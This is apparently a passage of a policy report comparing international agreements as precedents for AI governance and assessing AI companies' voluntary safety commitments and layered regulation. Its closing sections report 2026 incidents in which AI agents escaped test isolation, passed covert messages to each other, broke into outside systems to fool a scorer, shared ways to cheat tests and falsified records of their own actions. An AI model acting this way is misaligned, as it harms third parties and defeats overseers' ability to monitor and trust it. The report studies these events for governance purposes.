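The same method has given a worse result for the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on greenhouse gases for richer countries. Almer and Winkler (2015) found no significant effect on carbon dioxide emissions in any of the major emitters with binding targets. Other estimates put the reduction at about 7%. Power stations could filter out sulphur with existing equipment, while cutting carbon dioxide meant changing how whole economies produced energy. Kyoto therefore required much more of states, with no stronger means of making them comply.

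An AI treaty would be very hard to evaluate in this way because no mix of other countries resembles the United States or China, the two states that matter most. Evidence would have to come mainly from case studies, which most people also use to judge the older agreements that AI proposals cite.

### Four agreements compared

| Agreement | Legal form | Monitoring | Consequences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
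| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Treaty | National reports, and scientists' measurements of the air | Limits on trade | Almost complete phase-out |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Treaty | Exchange of information, no inspections | Complaint to the Security Council | A vast secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Treaty | Declarations and inspections | Loss of rights, limits on trade | Declared stockpiles destroyed, some later attacks |
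| Basel Accord (1988) | Non-binding | National bank supervisors | Pressure from markets and other regulators | Adopted in more than 100 countries |

#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article, reports that the protocol's members have phased out 98% of these substances and treats the protocol as an exception among environmental treaties.

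Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol. A country that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers, and its losses grew as more countries joined. From the early 1990s, a fund paid developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. Such help is rare. Koremenos found provisions for assistance in only six of the 234 agreements, including this one.

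The protocol was also easier to carry out because a few large companies produced most of the world's CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes.

Some of the decline would have happened anyway, since the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. But selection is a poor explanation for China and India, which stayed out in 1987 and joined only after other members had agreed to the fund.

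Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air, so monitoring does not depend on governments' honesty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one type had been rising for several years, although countries had declared almost no production. The scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

#### The two weapons conventions

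The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia was the first to use this procedure, in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme. The Council rejected its request for an investigation.

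The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, so its compliance is a clear example of selection. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention did not stop the Soviet programme, though it may have strengthened the taboo on these weapons, which no government now openly claims a right to possess.

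The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar ban but adds inspections. States declare their stocks and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors check the declarations, watch the destruction of weapons and visit commercial chemical plants. By July 2023, states had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of theirs, so the convention wasn't the only reason for the destruction. Inspections at least let each government see that the other was destroying its weapons as promised.

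Inspections have been less effective against states that hide weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors later concluded that its air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine, and in 2021 the other parties suspended its voting rights. Any party can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none has done so.

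The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention are both binding and have almost universal membership, so legal form cannot explain why the chemical convention did better. Inspections, which only the chemical convention has, probably explain part of the difference. But negotiators could agree on inspections partly because a militarily useful chemical arsenal fills bunkers that inspectors can count, whereas a laboratory can regrow a biological arsenal from a single vial.

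Hoffman's review found no benefit from oversight in general. But that category is broad, and a committee that reads national reports is much weaker than an inspector who can enter a factory.

#### The Basel Accord

A draft of *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman, 2003) uses the Basel Accord as an example of an international agreement that is not a treaty. In 1988, central bankers and supervisors from twelve countries agreed that international banks should have capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected. A bank with $100 million in ordinary business loans needed $8 million in capital, and one with the same amount in home loans, which counted half, needed $4 million.

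No parliament ratified the 1988 Basel Accord on bank capital, yet more than 100 countries eventually put it into their own rules, and the EU made it binding through directives. Among large banks in the main industrial countries, average capital rose from 9.3% of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996.

The Basel Accord spread because regulators wanted safer banks but feared that stricter rules at home would help foreign competitors. Britain and the United States agreed on a common standard in 1987. Foreign banks needed access to London and New York, so other governments had a strong reason to negotiate. Later, a bank from a country that ignored the accord risked higher borrowing costs and suspicion from foreign supervisors. Regulators already had legal power over their own banks, so a non-binding agreement could quickly become binding law.

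The Basel record has weaknesses. The average bank was above the 8% minimum before the accord began, so many banks had to change little. Others moved into assets whose risks the formula understated, and the rules failed to prevent the financial crisis of 2008. Governments have also been slow to apply the latest standards, which were due in January 2023 but which no treaty required them to adopt. Britain postponed most of them until 2027, and the United States missed the date by more than two years.

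#### The effect of legal form

In these four cases, legal form alone is a poor guide to results. The non-binding Basel Accord changed national rules around the world, while a binding convention failed to stop the Soviet biological weapons programme. Guzman assumes that soft law affects states less than a treaty does if all else is equal, but these cases always differ in other ways too. The dispute over the IMF's Article VIII comes closer to isolating the effect of the legal commitment, which was modest but real.

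Treaties can also matter because they provide a legal basis for some measures. Inspectors need legal authority to enter a private factory abroad, and a ban on trade with non-members is easier to defend under trade law if it rests on a treaty. The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention needed legal force for such measures. The Basel banking standards did not need a treaty because national supervisors already had the powers the standards relied on, but few countries have a regulator with comparable powers over frontier AI.

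### How far the cases carry over to AI

#### Who holds the technology

*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) points out that private companies have a much larger role in AI safety than they had in nuclear arms control. Governments build and guard nuclear weapons themselves. The role of companies in frontier AI is closer to their role in CFCs and banking, where a few large firms dominated and governments could regulate them through national law.

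The comparison with CFCs is weaker on profits, because DuPont could make money from safer chemicals but AI developers have no substitute that offers the same abilities without the danger. In the Basel comparison, the two financial centres that imposed the first standard were allies with similar worries about their banks, while the United States and China are rivals who each fear falling behind. Like those centres, the EU could use access to its market to impose a standard, but it does not host most of the leading developers.

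#### What inspectors could count

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for halting large training runs, modelled partly on the chemical weapons regime. Inspectors could track chips and visit large data centres much as they now check chemical plants, where most work is also legitimate.

A finished model is more like a biological culture, because someone can copy its files, hide them and run them elsewhere. McNamara notes that AI is easier to replicate than nuclear weapons, which makes its spread harder to stop. The chemical weapons approach is therefore most useful before and during training. Once a model has leaked, the Biological Weapons Convention is a more relevant precedent, and a much less encouraging one. A treaty that banned dangerous AI without inspections would have that convention's weakness from the start.

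Scientists noticed the rise in CFCs by measuring the atmosphere. Illegal training runs leave no similar trace, so outsiders would find it much harder to catch an AI developer cheating.

#### How fast it changes

Nuclear non-proliferation took about 25 years to negotiate and put into effect, according to McNamara. CFCs and nerve agents changed little while governments negotiated over them. By contrast, Al Ramiah and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the leading AI models grew about 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years. That is a doubling roughly every five and a half months.

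The most useful answer to this problem is in the Montreal Protocol, whose members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a vote that binds all of them, without a new round of ratifications. In 1987 they planned to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. By 1992 they had agreed that richer countries would stop producing these CFCs by 1996.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a similar process for AI, in which experts would lower the limit on computing power when standard tests showed that a new model matched the best earlier one using less computing power. But the Montreal Protocol's members found it easier to vote for stricter rules as substitutes became cheaper. Each reduction in the AI limit would instead rule out models that developers had just learned to build.

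## How far AI companies keep voluntary commitments

Private companies build most frontier models, so a government's promise to make these models safer often depends on what the companies do. Two large sets of voluntary commitments are old enough for researchers to check the results. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 companies, and Apple accepted them in July 2024. Companies made the second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Neither set has penalties for companies that break their commitments.

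### The Seoul promises

Nine of the original 16 signatories at Seoul were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu AI (China), now called Z.ai. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

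Each company promised a safety framework by that summit. The framework had to explain how the company chose its thresholds for intolerable risk, and give examples. According to the text in AGORA, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Suppose a company sets its risk threshold at the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model can do this. The company may add filters and test again. If it judges that the filters bring the risk below the threshold, it can release the model. If no safeguard works, it has promised not to develop or deploy the model.

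The company makes that judgement itself. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and their reasons. A company can therefore rewrite its framework without clearly breaking the Seoul commitments.

### Who published a framework

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of these documents called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table combines a version of that list from about March 2025 with the list of twelve published frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

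| Result | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (at first a draft) |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

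Twelve of the 20 signatories kept the commitment that was easiest to check, and the number was unchanged in December 2025. Mistral and Z.ai had published nothing by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, was more critical. Days after the deadline, it found that most of the original 16, including Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, had not met every part of the promise. METR recorded whether a document existed, while the Midas Project also judged its contents.

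Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before Seoul, but most of the others published theirs afterwards, several within days of the deadline. This timing is the best evidence that the commitments changed what companies did, but it is not conclusive because companies also knew that the EU would soon require similar documents.

### What the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, scored all twelve documents against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

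These percentages do not measure how much of the Seoul promise each company kept, because some of the criteria, such as having an executive risk officer and internal audits, are not required by the Seoul text. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Their finding on thresholds is more damaging, because thresholds were central to what the companies had promised. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without adding a measurable condition. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which does not commit them to taking those steps.

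The study rates documents, so it cannot establish how companies behave. A company may ignore a detailed framework or test its models carefully despite having a vague one.

### What companies could show they had done

Of all the voluntary commitments AI companies have made, researchers have most closely studied whether companies kept the 2023 White House commitments. These covered testing by internal and outside teams, information sharing, security, rewards for people who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on major social problems.

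Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published about itself up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

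The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7%, so the average cannot exceed 20.8%. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results, and only the lower figure is consistent with those scores.

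The highest average score, 92% for marking AI-generated content, overstates how well companies kept this commitment. Some companies got full marks because they made no image or audio models and so had nothing to mark. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

A company may also have scored zero only because it disclosed nothing. Companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and describing their security in detail may help thieves. In other cases, the scoring was generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% is therefore the share of indicators for which companies published acceptable evidence, and the share of promises they kept could be higher or lower.

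The study also doesn't estimate what companies would have done without the commitments. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. The same selection problem complicates research on treaties.

#### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's index is newer and covers more subjects. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the companies on that evidence. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66 out of 4.3, and Mistral lowest, at 0.33.

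The institute classifies the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. These labels are weak evidence because Anthropic's comes from its own answer to a survey, and the institute acknowledges it cannot independently verify what companies report.

Reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, the core of its Seoul commitment. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The tests may have protected customers, but they came too late to catch a danger to the company's own systems or staff.

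The graders could weight each indicator as they liked, and several are prominent advocates of stricter rules. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes the institute's long record of campaigning and quotes Mistral's reply that the index penalises open models, which businesses can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about Mistral's grade, but it does not explain why the company has not published the framework it promised.

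### Promises kept at a cost

There are few well-documented cases that test whether AI companies keep voluntary commitments when doing so hurts their business. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, one that anyone could download and modify, to run more safety tests. It released the model in August, only weeks later.

Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in 2026, giving up sales to the general public. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and could write working attacks without human guidance. In June, the company released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Holding Mythos back is the kind of restraint that governments wanted at Seoul. However, a company might also restrict such a model to avoid lawsuits or government action, so the case does not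 prove that Anthropic acted because of the pledge.

Anthropic also lost a contract with the US Department of Defense after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model. It objected to uses in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The company had set these limits itself, and they were not part of the Seoul commitments. It had less control over the uses it did allow. When journalists asked about a strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

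### Promises missed and rewritten

Some companies were slow to keep the testing promise they had made at Bletchley. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that, almost six months after the summit, three of four major developers had still not given the British institute the pre-release access they had agreed to provide. There was some progress later. Wang and colleagues write that agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American institute direct access to their models.

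The most serious retreat concerns the promise to stop. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds:

- Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.
- OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
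- Google DeepMind effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta also weakened its commitments.

Companies can defend these changes, because the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one overtakes it. But the original pledges were meant for exactly the situation in which rivals keep going, since a company hardly needs a pledge to stop when they have stopped too. If three developers each promise to pause only when the other two do, all three can cross a dangerous threshold and carry on without breaking their promises.

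It is less clear whether the revisions break the Seoul commitments. The Seoul text has no exception for competition, but it lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. Stelling and colleagues had already found some commitments weakening in 2025 without clear justification. They recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, so that outsiders can tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment.

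In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Both said that several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Neither offered to pause first or specified what would trigger or end a pause.

### Commitments with legal backing

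The index allows a rough comparison between companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice and companies that did not. The code is backed by binding duties in the AI Act.

| Company | EU Code of Practice | Seoul framework by June 2026 | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | 2.01 |
| Meta | Declined | Published | 1.32 |
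| Z.ai | No public position | Not published | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No public position | Did not join at Seoul | 0.87 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Published | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No public position | Did not join at Seoul | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Signed | Not published | 0.33 |

Signing the Code is a poor guide to the rest of a company's record. Mistral came last in the index despite signing, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. The top three companies all signed, but Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks long before the Code. The comparison is also slightly circular, because signing the Code is one of the index's 37 indicators.

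Mistral's gap may be smaller than it looks, because the AI Office may have an unpublished framework from the company. Such confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to check whether signatories follow the Code.

Signatories still handled incident reporting very differently. Anthropic had written procedures for detecting serious incidents and reporting them under EU and Californian law. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, although it had signed the Code, which sets reporting deadlines.

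All of this evidence dates from before August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and there is very little from after that date. The Commission has publicly described some of its questions to companies, but their answers remain confidential, so outsiders cannot compare signatories with non-signatories. It is too early to conclude either that the Code works better than the Seoul commitments or that it makes no difference.

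Law does seem to have led companies to publish more documentation. According to the index, five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American legal deadlines approached. Four of those five also weakened their pause pledges, which a company can do while still meeting a duty to write a framework.

California's SB 53 goes further by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to write them vaguely, because precise commitments are easier to violate.

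Governments can also act without relying on a company's promises. Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it under export controls, citing national security. The order did not enforce a safety pledge or prove that the model was unsafe. The Seoul commitments give no government or other outsider comparable power.

### The White House accord of September 2026

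The American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, President Trump published them as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

The companies agreed to four protections: controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards (Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). These address real weaknesses, since seven of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored zero on internal audit, and the 2026 index found almost no independent review of companies' safety tests.

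The accord is voluntary, although its supporters call it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes it as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The text leaves room for later federal legislation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes much of it but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers self-regulation to government rules.

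The accord's most useful addition is a timetable, which the White House's AI task force agreed with the companies in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal safety team and a partnership with outside evaluators. By 31 January 2027, it should have internal controls and an independent committee to review compliance. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

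The 2023 White House commitments had no deadlines and no mechanism for monitoring compliance, which Wang and colleagues considered a basic design flaw. Outsiders should be able to check fairly easily whether a company has set up a team or a committee, but the quality of the new bodies will be much harder to judge. Google DeepMind and OpenAI already pay some of their outside testers, for example, which may make them less independent. An auditor would also need access to the relevant models, freedom to publish its findings, and some assurance that the company would act on them.

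### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge is broader and much harder to test. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and on 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, published ten principles from the talks. They call for AI that serves people and the environment, caution with the most advanced systems, human accountability, and a fair distribution of AI's benefits and burdens. They also cover work and education, which the Seoul commitments barely address.

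The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, and names participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes such companies as signatories, but Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. It is therefore uncertain which companies have formally committed to anything.

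One principle is that developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". Critics can quote this to a company that hides a dangerous test result, which may embarrass it. To check compliance in ordinary cases, critics would need to know which tests a safe model has to pass and what a transparent developer has to publish.

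## Whether several layers of rules protect better than one

In a layered regime, several binding and non-binding instruments apply to the same activity at once. Frontier developers already work under one. OpenAI, for example, has made voluntary commitments at summits, must follow the AI Act in Europe and a state law in California, and is subject to ordinary criminal and civil law. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These events make it possible to compare what each layer did.

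### The case for several layers

Any single rule has gaps, and a second rule may cover them. A product safety law may not apply to a model that its developer never sells, but a law against breaking into computers can apply whether or not the software is for sale. The people who apply the rules also see different evidence. A company's safety committee can read internal test records, and a court can hear from the victim.

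Several layers are also harder to abolish. The American executive order of 2023 required developers to report very large training runs until a new president revoked it. The revocation did not affect the companies' own commitments or the AI Act.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of other international bodies to compare one global AI institution with many overlapping ones. They warn that a central institution can be "brittle". It may fail to adapt, an industry may capture it, and its public failure could discredit better proposals. A decentralised system collapses only if all its parts fail at once.

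Smaller forums can be faster too. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Separate agreements may also win over a major power that would refuse a single comprehensive one.

### The case against

Overlapping rules can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. These replacements added to global warming, and the treaty's members took almost thirty years to agree an amendment that dealt with them.

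Having several forums also lets governments and companies choose the one that suits them, which scholars call forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues describe how richer countries resisted a United Nations trade body's work on intellectual property and moved the subject to a specialised agency, then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. An AI company could do something similar by citing its voluntary commitments whenever a parliament considers a law, or by testing its riskiest models where the rules are lightest.

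Forum shopping sometimes helps, however. When talks on landmines stalled in one body, campaigners and willing governments negotiated a ban elsewhere.

Following many forums is expensive. Large companies and rich countries can send experts to every meeting, while poorer countries and civil society groups cannot. This weakens the argument that a single institution is easier to capture because lobbyists have only one target.

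Several layers of rules can also make it unclear who should act. If five bodies could investigate an incident, each may wait for another to start, and the company can tell each of them that someone else is already dealing with it.

Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one could be worse. In the meantime, they recommend checking whether the existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate their work and fill gaps. Their article predates all the AI-specific laws discussed here, so it is more useful as a guide to what to check than as evidence about the present rules.

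### When every layer has the same gap

The number of layers matters less than whether they fail for the same reasons. Invented numbers show how large the difference can be.

If three layers of rules each miss half of all incidents, and the misses are independent, then 12.5% of incidents (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) escape all three.

Now suppose that companies never disclose 40% of incidents, and that every layer depends on disclosure. All three layers miss that 40%. Each layer still misses half of all incidents, so it must also miss another 10%, which is one in six of the incidents that companies do disclose. If these further misses are independent, the disclosed incidents that all three layers miss make up 60% × (1/6)³, or about 0.3%, of all incidents. In total, about 40.3% escape.

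| Invented case | Missed by each layer | Missed by all three | Missed after adding a fourth layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 50% | 12.5% | 6.3%, if the fourth is like the others |
| All layers depend on disclosure | 50% | 40.3% | 40.0%, if the fourth also depends on disclosure; 20.1%, if it finds half of all incidents without the company's help |

Evaluating each layer separately would not reveal whether the layers share a gap. When they do, another rule of the same kind adds almost nothing. It helps much more to add a rule that works differently or to make companies disclose more.

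### The incidents of summer 2026

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI reduced their usual safeguards. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training runs had already found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared internal system. An internal team noticed both this and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was, and the tests resumed after repairs.

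By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer instead. OpenAI (2026) first described the break-in as an attempt to get the test solutions, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked.

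Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July.

METR's account is the most independent available, but it has limits. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says it marked every important redaction. David Krueger, an AI researcher quoted in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), objects that METR has access "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and has reason to stay on good terms with the company.

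#### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest case was in April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

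Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, so they mostly mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued, Mythos 5 suspected it but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and cautions that three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

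Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### How each layer responded

#### Declarations and company commitments

Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul commitments, which both companies had accepted, set a deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI said it would submit its findings to its safety committees under its own framework, so the voluntary rules did at least provide an internal procedure.

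The companies did more than these commitments required. OpenAI disclosed the break-in within two days of the alarm, shut down the main model and invited METR to investigate. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also stopped some of its training for that period. OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's review, which found incidents that the victims had missed. It is hard to credit the Seoul text with any of this, because Hugging Face had already gone public and OpenAI had strong reasons to explain itself.

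OpenAI was less forthcoming about another case. Its agents had used a largely abandoned German wiki as a message board for about two months, sharing ways to cheat on tests. OpenAI confirmed this in September, only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. The company replied that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour and promised to write one.

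Governments had no shared procedure in July either. The United States and China announced their incident channel only in September.

#### The AI Act

The Commission could not enforce the Act's duties for the most capable models until 2 August 2026. Both companies had disclosed the break-ins by then. Whether the duties cover internal tests is disputed.

If they do, the Code of Practice, which both companies signed, sets the deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that these run from when a provider becomes aware of the incident, and that the limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. If OpenAI's period began when it made the connection with Hugging Face, it would have had until 25 July. Anthropic would have had until 29 July. A regulator might argue that OpenAI's period began earlier, because some of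 its staff had seen warning signs in May.

Signatories must also explain the causes of an incident and send updates every four weeks until they resolve it. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These reports go to regulators, not the public.

OpenAI sent the Commission a report about the hijacked German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes the Commission's spokesman as confirming that the report arrived but refusing to say when. The article also points out a gap in the Code, since no deadline clearly applied when the agents had stolen nothing and caused no measurable harm. In a separate case in May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. *Europe Says Its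 AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about that case.

#### The Council of Europe convention

The convention did not apply because it was not yet in force. Even if it had been, it would have bound governments and not the companies, and its exclusion for research might have covered the tests. A government could have argued that an intrusion into real databases threatened human rights and so fell outside the exclusion, but only after the incident became known.

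#### California's SB 53

SB 53 had been in force since January 2026 and applied to both companies. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or less if someone is in imminent danger, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

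Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that exposed credentials and test data is far below that threshold. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events".

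SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and had falsified them on a small scale in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. California could argue that this qualifies because the tests measured hacking, not deception of OpenAI. OpenAI could answer that the falsified records did not show a catastrophic risk.

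SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act on internal models. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, as Sidley Austin notes, so the state need not rely entirely on developers. However, incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

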